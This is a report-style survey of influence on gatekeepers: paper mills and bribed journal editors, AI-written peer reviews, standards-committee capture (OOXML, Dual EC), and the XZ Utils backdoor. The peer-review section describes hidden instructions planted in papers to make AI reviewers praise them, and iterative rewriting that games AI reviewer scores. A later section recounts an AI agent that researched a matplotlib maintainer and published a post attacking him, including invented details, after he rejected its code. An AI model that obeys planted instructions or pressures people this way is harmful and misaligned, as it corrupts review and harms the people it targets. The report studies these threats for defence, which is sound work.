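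A small influence on reviewers matters most for borderline papers, whose acceptance already depends heavily on who reads them. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, cite a 2014 experiment at the NeurIPS conference in which two independent committees disagreed on about 25% of acceptance decisions. If one of four reviewers raises a score from 3 to 8 out of 10, the average rises by 1.25 points. That could get a borderline paper accepted, though an area chair might question why one reviewer's score is so much higher than the rest.

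### Editors who let fraud through

Paper mills are businesses that sell mass-produced papers, often fabricated, to researchers who need publications. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examined whether particular editors were helping them at PLOS ONE, a journal that names the editor responsible for each article. The journal had published 276,956 articles since 2006 and retracted 702 of them. For each of 18,329 editors, the researchers calculated how many retractions to expect by chance, given the years that editor worked. They did the same for critical comments on PubPeer, a website where scientists point out problems in published papers.

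A study of PLOS ONE identified 45 editors who had accepted far more problem papers than chance would explain, or whose own papers had gone unusually often to such editors. These 45 made up 0.25% of all editors and handled 1.3% of the articles, but 30.2% of the retracted ones. About 6% of the articles they handled were retracted, compared with 0.2% for other editors. The journal had also retracted papers written by 25 of the 45.

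These editors' true share of the fraud is probably below 30.2%. The researchers selected most of them because of their problem papers, and a journal that suspects an editor is likely to recheck everything that editor accepted. The record of who handled whose papers is better evidence of collusion. One group of editors, based in four countries and active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another. PLOS ONE has retracted more than half of the articles they accepted, with almost identical notices. The journal is supposed to assign editors at random, but it struggles to find enough of them and lets authors recommend one, so an author has a fair chance of getting the editor they want.

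At ten journals from Hindawi, a publisher owned by Wiley, the same test flagged 53 editors for retractions, six of them at more than one journal. The ISSN International Centre's *Paper mills are bribing editors at scholarly journals, Science investigation finds* (2024) says that publishers such as Wiley have retracted thousands of compromised papers.

Some paper mills have paid journal editors to accept papers. Nicholas Wise, a Cambridge researcher who investigates scientific fraud, found Facebook posts in which a Chinese mill called Olive Academic offered editors money to do so. George Washington University's *Paper Mills Are Bribing Journal Editors as Retractions Soar* reports payments of up to $20,000 and a list of more than 50 editors who had signed on. That figure came from the mill's own recruiting material, according to an extract of the original report on Slashdot, so it may be exaggerated.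 The investigation, by Science and Retraction Watch, identified more than 30 editors of reputable journals who appeared to have acted improperly, according to Research Professional News. Mills had also placed their own agents on editorial boards.

An editor is worth bribing because one person can accept many papers. The busiest PLOS ONE editor whom Richardson and colleagues singled out had handled 852 articles. A broker called the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA) advertises journals in which it guarantees publication. ARDA listed 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. Many universities use a database called Scopus to decide which publications count. When Scopus dropped a group of the journals ARDA listed, ARDA removed them from its website and added others.

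Reviewers can also use fake identities. Investigations at several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025 found 94 fake profiles of reviewers and senior reviewers.

Most of this developed before language models could write a passable paper. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the number of suspected paper-mill papers doubles every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for the scientific literature as a whole, though they acknowledge that better detection could explain some of the growth. AI makes the papers cheaper to produce, but it does less to help mills guarantee that an editor will accept them, which is what customers value most.

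### Do reviewers follow an AI's suggestions?

The best evidence that AI can change what reviewers write comes from a benign experiment at ICLR 2025. Thakkar and colleagues built a tool that compared each new review with the paper and looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the tool privately sent them suggestions for improving it. Reviewers knew the suggestions came from AI and could ignore them.

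The researchers randomly selected about half of the conference's 44,831 reviews, and 18,946 of these received suggestions. Reviewers revised 26.6% of them, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The revised reviews grew by an average of 80 words. In a blind comparison of 100 reviews whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions, two AI researchers preferred the new version 89% of the time.

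Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that could be due to chance. But the tool only asked reviewers to explain their existing opinions better and never argued for or against a paper, so this result is weak evidence of what a biased tool could do. The experiment shows that reviewers will act on an AI's suggestions, but it doesn't show that anyone has manipulated them this way.

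It also shows that few people would need to be involved. One small team's tool reached thousands of reviewers for about 50 cents per review. If the people who wrote such a tool's instructions slightly favoured one kind of paper, a reviewer who saw only a handful of suggestions would be unlikely to notice.

### How many reviews does AI write?

Some reviewers let AI write the whole review. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-written and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Pangram makes and sells the detector he used, and also published the results.

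To measure the detector's errors, Emi ran it on ICLR reviews from 2022, when reviewers had little access to AI writing tools. It classified none as fully AI-written and wrongly detected light AI editing in about one in 1,000. Pangram puts its general false positive rate at one in 10,000. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag about eight of the roughly 76,000 reviews from 2026, so false alarms cannot explain the 21%. The 2022 results are less reliable for people whose own writing has since come to resemble a chatbot's.

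Academic researchers reached a similar figure with their own detector. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) examined samples of reviews from ICLR and the journal Nature Communications. According to *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026), the detector flagged about 20% of the ICLR reviews and 12% of the Nature Communications reviews from 2025 as AI-generated, up from almost none before 2022. Both figures may be too low, because the detector mainly picks up text that people have barely edited and might miss reviews from unfamiliar models. Detectors also differ greatly in accuracy. In a biomedical test cited in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, detectors mistook 82.8% of AI-written reviews for human ones.

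Some reviewers use AI after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML, another large AI conference, tested for this. The organisers hid an instruction in each paper that told any AI reading it to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. They caught 506 reviewers, who had written 795 reviews, about 1% of the conference's total. The chance of even one false accusation was 0.0001. The number of reviewers caught is a minimum, since the method mainly detected people who gave the paper to a chatbot and copied out the answer.

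Emi found that reviews with more AI-written text gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. That is plausible, but reviewers who take shortcuts may be more lenient to begin with.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The ICML trap worked because chatbots often follow instructions hidden in a document. In tests before the deadline, most leading models did so more than 80% of the time. Some authors had already exploited this weakness to help their own papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions in 17 papers from 14 universities in eight countries, according to The Japan Times.

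Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 18 papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post work before publication. The instructions were in white or microscopic text, which a person would overlook but software extracts with the rest of the paper. Most were to praise the paper or recommend accepting it. Three papers contained a full plan for the review, including the trivial faults it should mention.

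Lin found no examples on four other preprint sites. But authors could put an instruction in the copy they send to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper, so the true number may be much higher.

One defence was that the text was a trap for lazy reviewers. Lin rejects this because a genuine trap would use a neutral instruction, as ICML's later did, whereas these instructions all favoured the author. Many of the papers also used nearly identical wording, which suggests researchers were copying a trick from one another.

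Lin did not establish whether the hidden instructions helped any of the 18 papers. He cites an experiment in which planted text raised AI reviewers' average score from 5.34 to 7.99, but in his own test the instructions made no difference when he explicitly asked the chatbot for criticism.

### Swaying an AI reviewer with ordinary wording

Editors can search for hidden white text, but it is much harder to object to a well-written abstract. Several studies from 2026 tested whether visible changes in wording could also raise an AI reviewer's score.

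In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent revise more than 500 recent papers without changing their experiments, figures, equations or results. The agent read an AI reviewer's comments, rewrote parts such as the abstract and discussion, submitted the new version and kept it if the review improved. After up to eight rounds, scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point.

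One paper's score rose from 3 to 6. The AI reviewer had criticized it for using only two datasets, but when the revised paper called them "complementary data regimes", the reviewer repeated the phrase and counted it as a strength. Changing how a paper presented its contribution worked better than polishing its sentences, but papers with real gaps in their experiments usually stalled at about 5 to 5.5. Luck may also have inflated the average gain, because AI scores vary from one reading to the next and the agent kept the highest-scoring versions.

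The effects were smaller in a study that mostly changed one feature at a time. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, produced 4,080 rewritten versions of 120 ICLR submissions, varying features such as how boldly a paper claimed to be new. Favourable changes raised the overall score by 0.16 points on average, and unfavourable ones lowered it by 0.14. The most effective change was drawing more attention to the paper's existing numerical results, which raised the score by as much as 0.93 points. Applying all the favourable changes together helped considerably when Claude Opus 4.8 did the rewriting but hardly at all when GPT-5.5 did. Telling the AI reviewers to be strict lowered their scores without reliably making them harder to sway.

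The two results conflict less than they appear to. When Yang and colleagues rewrote only once instead of in repeated rounds, they gained only 0.25 to 0.33 points. Trying many versions and discarding the failures seems to matter more than any one rhetorical device, and AI makes that tedious work much easier. Yang and colleagues also used older models as reviewers.

Confident wording alone can raise a paper's score from AI reviewers. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) created a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 ICLR papers and had six AI reviewers score them. Depending on the model, the confident version got the higher score 1.3 to 7 times as often as the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in the confident version and 2.8% only in the cautious one. Whether the English sounded native made little difference.

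Most of this gap is a penalty for caution. Compared with the original papers, the cautious versions scored lower with all six reviewers, while the confident versions scored significantly higher with only two. The cautious versions were rather extreme, though, with about nine times as many hedging expressions as the originals. An author probably gains little by sounding more confident than usual, but may score lower by dwelling on every uncertainty.

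None of these studies changed a real decision. If one of a paper's four reviewers relies entirely on AI and that reviewer's score rises by 1.21 points, the average rises by only 0.3. The effect would be greater if several reviewers used similar models, or if the conference supplied the AI review. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence began supplying AI reviews with its 2026 conference, where every paper received one, without a score, alongside its human reviews. Authors who know which model a conference uses can test their drafts on it and revise them before submitting. Yang and colleagues point out that such revisions break no current conference rule.

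### The OpenReview leak

Human reviewers are harder to pressure when nobody knows who they are. On 27 November 2025 ICLR learned that a bug in OpenReview, the website that it and many other conferences use for reviewing, had exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed the bug within about an hour, but somebody had already copied the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total, and those details were circulating online. The next morning the organisers found that one user had posted comments identifying the reviewers of 600 papers.

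According to ICLR's organisers, people who were neither authors nor reviewers harassed and intimidated several reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers also learned of attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. They later reported that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores. Some people may have known about the bug since 11 November, so the pressure could have begun more than two weeks before the organisers heard of it.

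ICLR restored every review to its state before the discussion period and gave each paper a new area chair. This undid any score changes that resulted from bribes or threats, but also those made by reviewers whom the authors had honestly persuaded. ICLR does not report how many reviewers were pressured or gave in. The damage elsewhere seems to have been slight. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports a very minor impact, because its reviewers had nearly finished their work.

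ICLR does not mention AI when describing the threats and bribes. But the leaked names, together with the reviews ICLR publishes, would help someone make the kind of personal approach that false consultancies have tried with officials.

### Career fraud and attempts to steer a field

People who buy papers from a mill want a publication for their CV and usually have no reason to care what it concludes. A journal on ARDA's list that was supposed to cover HIV/AIDS care published an article about roasting hazelnuts. The hidden instructions of 2025 were similarly self-serving, since each was meant to get a good review for the paper that contained it.

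Career fraud can still distort a field even when nobody intends it to. Richardson and colleagues compared closely related subjects in RNA biology. Retractions peaked at about 4% of papers on microRNAs and cancer, compared with about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9. The rate of corrections for honest errors was similar in every subject, at 1.5% to 2.5%, which suggests that scientists checked all the subjects about equally and that the difference in fraud is real. A researcher who summarises the literature on microRNAs and cancer may therefore be including many fabricated results.

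Deliberately steering a field means getting its journals to favour a particular conclusion, such as that a chemical is safe. Sponsors can do this by choosing which research to fund, without corrupting a reviewer. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades funding research to cast doubt on the harms of smoking. An operator can also avoid review altogether, as the people behind the International Burke Institute did when they tried to post fabricated papers on research-sharing sites.

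Capturing reviewers would leave different traces from a paper mill. A mill's papers cover whatever its customers want, while papers accepted by captured reviewers would tend to agree with one another. The same few people would also keep rejecting work that reached the opposite conclusion, but most journals keep rejections secret, so outsiders usually can't see this second sign. ICLR publishes its reviews, so researchers could test whether certain reviewers mark down one conclusion regardless of quality. Even a clear pattern might only mean that those reviewers sincerely share a view, so an investigator would also need evidence of payments or shared instructions.

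Researchers who study scientific fraud look for retractions, duplicated images and nonsensical phrases. Their methods are poorly suited to finding papers meant to steer a field, which would probably contain competent work with a carefully chosen emphasis. Their failure to find such papers is therefore weak evidence that steering is rare.

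## Can standards committees and software maintainers be captured?

A patient outsider can take over a small software project, as somebody did with the compression software XZ Utils between 2021 and 2024. Standards committees are harder to take over because they have more members and hold formal votes, but organised participants have won approval for contested standards, mainly by doing much of the drafting. None of the successful cases depended on AI.

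Peer reviewers judge finished work, but standards committees and software maintainers also let outsiders write part of the text or code. An outsider can therefore gain influence just by making useful contributions.

### How committees write a standard

A technical standard is a written specification, such as a file format or a safety test, that many companies agree to follow. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national bodies such as Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI, and each country has one vote. A company or charity joins its national body, usually for a fee, and can then ask for a seat on the "mirror committee" that decides the country's position. Individual experts write each standard's text in smaller working groups, where they don't represent their countries.

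The work usually starts from a rough draft. Members send written comments, an editor proposes an answer to each, and the group discusses any points still in dispute. The national bodies then comment and vote on the result.

Before the vote, a working group tries to reach consensus. ISO defines consensus as general agreement, without sustained opposition on important issues from any significant part of the interests concerned. Unanimity is not required, and the group's convenor judges whether consensus exists. This gives persistent members an advantage, because those who can no longer afford to attend cannot sustain an objection. A text may therefore reach consensus because its critics have left.

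A convenor can also mistake coordination for broad support. One expert interviewed for Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) recalled a meeting where people from seven countries made very similar points and turned out to "have the same line manager". The Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying in the European Union.

Drafting gives members power because few of them do it. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the standards. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as the first draft, and everyone else then has to argue for changes. This resembles the subsidy of work that Hall and Deardorff describe.

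### OOXML and the votes of 2007 and 2008

Microsoft used this advantage with Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format of its Office programs. It gave 2,000 pages of documentation to Ecma International, an industry standards body, where two Microsoft employees chaired the committee on the format. The specification grew to about 6,000 pages. Ecma approved it in December 2006, then submitted it to two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, under a fast-track procedure. Opponents included free-software groups and two of Microsoft's competitors, IBM and Sun Microsystems, which backed a rival format that ISO had already approved.

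About ten countries became participating members of the joint ISO and IEC committee in the months before the ballot, and most of them voted in favour. In Sweden, more than 20 companies joined the national committee at the last minute, many of them Microsoft partners. A Microsoft employee had sent a memo asking two partners to join and vote yes in return for "marketing contributions". Microsoft said that the employee had acted outside company policy and that it had retracted the memo when it found out. The Swedish body cancelled its vote, which had been 80% in favour, but the reason it gave was that one company had voted more than once.

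The proposal failed in the ballot that closed on 2 September 2007. It needed yes votes from two-thirds of the participating members that voted yes or no, and got 17 of 32 (53%). No more than a quarter of all votes could be negative, but 18 of 69 (26%) were.

Recruiting new members would have been an inefficient way to reach a two-thirds majority. With 15 participating members opposed, supporters would have needed another 13 countries to join and vote yes, but only five opponents to change sides or seven to abstain.

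Ecma answered 1,027 distinct comments on the draft Office Open XML standard in a 1,600-page document, which the national bodies had six weeks to read. That is about 53 pages every working day, not counting the time needed to check the answers against the specification. In February 2008 delegates met in Geneva for five days to consider 873 proposed changes. They discussed about a fifth of them and voted on the rest by filling in a form. The national bodies then had 30 days to reconsider their votes, and several switched to yes. On 2 April ISO and the IEC announced that the standard had passed, with 75% of participating members in favour and 14% of all votes against.

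Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. The heads of ISO and the IEC advised against taking the appeals further because the national bodies had decided the matter under the rules, and ISO published the standard in November 2008. People still disagree about how fair the process was. The Swedish memo is good evidence that somebody tried to recruit votes, but Sweden's vote did not count. The countries that changed sides may have been responding to lobbying, to the 873 changes or to both. The workload is harder to defend because it left delegates, like the regulators Wagner describes, with more material than they could check.

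### Dual EC DRBG and the trusted expert

The US National Security Agency (NSA) got its random number generator into an American standard without needing to recruit voters. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the encryption standards that federal agencies must follow and many companies copy. NIST relied heavily on the NSA, which employs many cryptographers but also breaks codes. In June 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. One of them, Dual EC DRBG, came from the NSA and was far slower than the others.

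Dual EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a type of curve whose points mathematicians can add together. At each step the generator has a secret number, r. It outputs most of the x-coordinate of rQ, which is Q added to itself r times, and uses the x-coordinate of rP to produce the next secret number. There is no known practical way to work out r from rQ. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ. Then

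e × (rQ) = r × (eQ) = rP

Anyone who knows e can therefore use one output to find the generator's next secret. The generator omits 16 bits from each output, so an eavesdropper has to try up to 65,536 possibilities and check them against a little more output. A computer can do this quickly and can then predict every later number.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, presented this weakness at a conference in 2007. They did not accuse the NSA of choosing the points for this purpose. The algorithm was still in NIST's standard in September 2013, when journalists using documents leaked by Edward Snowden reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards and had become the sole editor of this one. NIST then advised against using Dual EC and withdrew it in 2014.

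RSA Security made Dual EC the default in a popular software library in 2004, two years before NIST published its standard. The press reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to do this. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product. Early adoption like this helps a draft get through a committee because the draft's sponsor can point to existing users.

Nobody has publicly produced the number e, and the NSA has not admitted knowing it. A deliberate back door is still the most likely explanation, given the leaked documents and the lack of a good technical reason to prefer such a slow generator. The NSA took part under its own name, so checking identities would not have helped. Outside experts found the problem within about a year, but their warning did not get the algorithm removed.

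### The European committee on AI standards

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as risk management and human oversight, but leaves much of the detail to standards. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards, and they gave the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the Commission has approved a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. Earlier standards of this kind dealt mostly with product safety, but these also cover fundamental rights, so the committee has to settle questions such as how much bias is acceptable.

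CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory used mostly LinkedIn to identify 143 people who said they took part or whom others described as taking part.

| Represented | People identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

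Corporations and consultancies together account for 78 of the 143 people on the Observatory's list, or 55%. Their true share of the committee could be quite different because it had more than 200 registered experts. If it had exactly 200, including everyone on the list, the share would be between 39% and 68%, depending on who the other 57 were. The Observatory sees no reason to expect bias in this self-reporting, but consultants may be keener than civil servants to advertise their committee work on LinkedIn.

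However, the figures are largely undisputed. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledges that industry has a majority and calls this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, which need industry's input. It adds that consumer, worker and rights groups are much better represented than in other work on product safety. The Commission also assesses each standard before giving it legal effect, and the European Parliament and national governments can object.

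Wanting people who build AI systems to help write the standards is reasonable, but it does not explain why one company needs several seats. The Observatory found four current Microsoft employees and four from IBM. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office, and insiders said that some firms also pay consultants to speak for them elsewhere. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent, which is the closest JTC 21 comes to a false front, although they use their own names.

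Holding a majority of seats does not guarantee the result. Large technology companies pushed JTC 21 to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The standard's editor, a Microsoft employee, was also editing the corresponding European text. Other members objected that the standard covers how an organisation runs itself, while the AI Act regulates products. The standard also treats risk mainly as risk to the organisation, and the Commission agreed that this did not fit the Act. The committee decided to go through the standard line by line and keep what was suitable.

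The companies did not get what they asked for, but the argument delayed the work by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that big firms welcomed delay because they preferred to settle matters at ISO, where fewer critics take part. Existing international texts also shaped the European drafts, more than a third of which closely resembled ISO or IEC standards.

About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The confederation attended, as did groups representing consumers and small businesses. The Observatory has complained to the European Ombudsman about the process, and the European Commission has had to answer the resulting inquiry. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw also use JTC 21 as an example in the University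 of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, arguing that well-resourced firms can shape standards to suit their commercial interests. This is a serious risk, but showing that JTC 21 has been captured would require evidence from the finished standards, such as weak requirements that only the large companies wanted.

### How an outsider took over XZ Utils

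Standards committees have rules about who may vote, but many software projects have only a maintainer. Lasse Collin had maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby for more than a decade. Most Linux systems use the software to compress files, yet only about ten people were active in its chat channel.

The *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent Collin a small, harmless improvement, followed by others. In April 2022 "Jigar Kumar" started complaining that Collin was too slow to accept Jia Tan's work, although Collin had already accepted four pieces of it. "Dennis Ens" joined in the following month. When Collin explained that he had long-term mental health problems, Ens expressed some sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the project. By the end of June, Collin was calling Jia Tan "practically a co-maintainer already".

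The people who complained used email addresses that appeared nowhere else online, so they were probably sockpuppets, though nobody has proved that Jia Tan ran them. Their messages strengthened the effect of Jia Tan's patches by making Collin feel that he was failing his users while an obvious helper was waiting.

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) classifies everything Jia Tan did over the 29 months of the operation. Documentation and translation made up more of the work than code did. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, answered users' questions and moved the project to a new website, which gave the attacker control of its accounts. Only eight of the recorded changes were malicious. The rest looked like the work of an enthusiastic volunteer, and much of it was useful.

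In February 2024 Jia Tan hid malicious code in XZ Utils test files that looked like damaged archives. The script that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public code that other programmers would normally review. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loads part of XZ Utils, so the back door would have let anyone with a secret key run commands without logging in.

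In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, describes how he found the back door. He noticed that remote logins were using an unusual amount of processor time, and measured a failed login at 0.8 seconds with the back door and 0.3 without it. He had also seen odd errors from a testing tool, and he traced both problems to XZ Utils. He published a warning on 29 March. The malicious versions had mostly reached only test releases of Linux, and no one is known to have used the back door.

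Freund needed skill to find the cause, but he was lucky that the back door caused a delay he could notice. A faster one could have spread much further. The attacker was also running out of time, because on 5 March the developers of a different program, apparently unaware of the attack, had accepted a change that would have stopped the login software from loading XZ Utils.

The case is a clear example of infiltration. As in the takeover of Croatian Wikipedia, fake supporters helped a candidate gain power. AI chatbots cannot have been essential, since Jia Tan was already close to becoming a maintainer when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

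Others have apparently tried something similar. In April 2024, *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam) reported suspicious emails to the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used web software. The senders wanted to become maintainers of a project they had done little work on. None of them received privileged access, according to The Record, and the foundation warned two other projects where it had seen suspicious patterns. Unlike Collin, OpenJS had security policies and several people to apply them.

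### An AI agent attacks a maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent tried to pressure Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps run the charting tool matplotlib, by attacking him in public. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Shambaugh, 2026) is his account. Matplotlib, which has about 130 million downloads a month, was receiving so much poor AI-generated code that it required each contribution to involve a human who understood it. When the agent, called MJ Rathbun, submitted a change intended to make the software faster, Shambaugh rejected it under this rule.

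The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, after looking through Shambaugh's past contributions and searching for personal information about him. The post accused him of prejudice and hypocrisy, claimed that he feared being replaced by AI, and included some invented details. The agent later apologised, but kept submitting code to other projects.

Shambaugh calls this an "autonomous influence operation against a supply chain gatekeeper". Whether it was autonomous depends on what the agent's owner did. The owner came forward anonymously, described the project as a social experiment, and denied ordering the attack post or reading it beforehand. They said they usually answered the agent's questions by telling it to respond by itself. The agent's instructions included "Don't stand down". According to activity records, it worked for 59 hours without a long break and published the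 post eight hours in. From this evidence, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was only pretending to be an AI. These are personal estimates, and nobody outside has seen the agent's full records.

The attack failed in its immediate aim of getting the code accepted into matplotlib. Shambaugh called it "ineffectual" in his first post, although he later described such harassment as effective in general. He was also unusually well prepared. He writes that he recognised the author as an AI, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and had time to publish his own account the same day.

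Collin faced milder criticism than Shambaugh did, and gave way. His critics seemed to be several human users, and they offered him a way to end the pressure by handing work to Jia Tan. Rathbun, openly an AI acting alone, offered Shambaugh only the code he had just refused. A more dangerous operation would combine the two methods, with some accounts criticising a tired maintainer while another patiently helps.

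### Would AI-written drafts, comments and personas help?

None of these cases shows AI capturing a standards committee or a software project. Committee members probably use chatbots to draft comments, as people in many other jobs do, but that alone would not be capture. AI's likely effect depends on which part of the work it replaces.

Drafting help would matter least to the companies that already dominate standards work, because they can afford to pay people to write. It could matter more to their critics. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told the Observatory that consolidating feedback while also taking part in meetings is a full-time job. A model could do much of the consolidating, but groups such as ETUC would still have no vote in JTC 21.

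Comments are a better target for abuse because a committee is expected to answer them. If an operator used AI to produce 1,000 plausible technical objections and the committee discussed each for ten minutes, the discussion would take 167 hours, or about 21 working days. The committee would probably settle most of the objections without discussion, as the delegates did in Geneva. This would give more power to the editor who proposes the answers, so an operator who wanted only delay might end up helping a rival who controlled the draft.

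False personas would help much more in software than in most standards work. A contributor to an open-source project may need only an email address and competent code. ISO's national bodies usually want a registered organisation and a fee, and important meetings often take place in person. A well-funded sponsor can get around these barriers by recruiting real companies, as the Microsoft employee tried to do in Sweden. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is more exposed to false personas than ISO because anyone can join its mailing lists without paying.

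Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could produce believable contributions to build false credibility. As on Wikipedia, AI could do most of the routine work, so one operator could help twenty projects at once and wait for a tired maintainer to hand over control. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of gaining control of at least one project would be 64%.

AI also tires maintainers. Matplotlib's volunteers spend time on low-quality AI-generated code even when nobody intends any harm, and an overwhelmed maintainer has more reason to welcome a competent helper. But these submissions have also made matplotlib stricter about newcomers, so a future attacker like Jia Tan might have to show in conversation that a real person understands the code.

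## Are campaigns against gatekeepers harder to detect?

Private approaches to gatekeepers are probably harder to detect than mass campaigns, because few people see them and no social media company holds data on them. The difference is smaller in communities that work in public, such as Wikipedia and open-source software projects. Nobody has measured what share of either kind of campaign goes undetected, so this judgment is based on how investigators find operations and on the cases they have exposed.

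### Why private approaches are hard to see

Investigators usually find mass campaigns through patterns across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 fake news sites that the company traced to a French advertising agency. The sites looked independent but used the same hosting, and most of the roughly 250 accounts promoting them were created in the same two months. One day in September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. An operator who sends a dozen different letters over several months creates no such pattern.

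Researchers can also train software to recognise fake accounts if they have enough examples. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop* describes models that look for pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X. On average, the models found 83% of the fake accounts, and 86% of the accounts they flagged were fake. But the test left out accounts that discuss only another country's politics, which are closer to what a patient infiltrator would use. A similar test on letters to officials would be difficult because the letters are in private inboxes.

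Targeting fewer people also reduces the chance that anyone will report the campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people see a mass campaign and each has a one in 10,000 chance of recognising and reporting it, so that at least one person almost certainly will. If an operator instead writes to twelve officials, each a hundred times as likely to report the deception, the chance that at least one does so is only about 11%.

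Officials who were deceived may also be too embarrassed to report it. If a campaign works, the result looks like an ordinary decision, because editors routinely accept articles and committees drop clauses, usually for legitimate reasons. An investigator has to show that the deception took place and that the gatekeeper would have decided differently without it.

### Why a small community may notice anyway

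Gatekeepers often know one another, so strangers stand out and warnings spread quickly, as they did among the fact-checkers that Operation Overload targeted. One suspicious recipient can also expose much more than one message. Nathan Calvin forwarded one odd email, which led to an investigation of the whole Acutus site, whereas reporting a fake account on X may only get that account removed.

Many gatekeeper communities also keep records that outsiders can inspect. Wikipedia stores every edit, software projects publish their code, and American agencies must release many of their emails on request. These records help only if somebody looks at them. Anyone could have read the edits by Portland's contractor, yet the arrangement lasted about a decade.

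Other bodies, such as most journals and the European committee on AI standards, make much less of their work public. A community's rules on openness may therefore affect detection more than its size does. By this reasoning, a deceptive edit to Wikipedia should be easier to find than a deceptive post in a closed Facebook group, and a deceptive briefing to a minister's adviser should be harder to find than either.

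### How investigators found the known cases

| Case | How it came to light | How long it had run |
|---|---|---|
| False Kuleba call to Senator Cardin | An alert recipient | Part of one call |
| The Wire by Acutus | An alert recipient | At least two months |
| Emails to the South Coast air board | Suspicious staff, then public records requests | Eight months from the vote to the press report |
| Iranian invented journalists | AI company logs | At least 15 months |
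| International Burke Institute | AI company logs | 18 months from the website's registration |
| XZ Utils | An accidental discovery | 29 months |
| Dual EC DRBG | A warning from outside experts, then a leak | Seven years from the standard to the leak |
| Portland's Wikipedia edits | Former insiders and the public edit history | About a decade |

The three longest-running cases consisted of what looked like normal work, such as edits and code. Recipients exposed two cases, both of which involved a pushy or odd request. This suggests that gatekeepers are better at noticing a clumsy demand than a useful contribution with a hidden purpose.

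In at least four of the eight cases, someone other than the targeted gatekeepers found the operation. That weakens the argument that small communities protect themselves, although gatekeepers may turn away many approaches that never become public cases.

The durations are also biased, because an operation that is still running undetected cannot appear in the table. They don't show that mass campaigns end sooner, either. Two Six Technologies found between 5,000 and 11,000 fake accounts active on X for each of Russia and China in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The accounts now post half as often and more slowly, which makes them look more human. Investigators can know about a campaign for years without being able to stop it, as Croatian Wikipedia's critics also found.

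Late discovery does more damage when the target is a gatekeeper, who may already have made the decision, as the air board had.

### What AI companies can see

AI has made some private operations easier to find. A deceptive letter may reach only one inbox, but an operator who drafts it with a commercial chatbot also leaves a copy with the company. OpenAI started by investigating social media posts about the Burke Institute, then uncovered the institute's copied research and hidden Russian links. According to NPR, the internal reports that Dark Clark's operators wrote with ChatGPT revealed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

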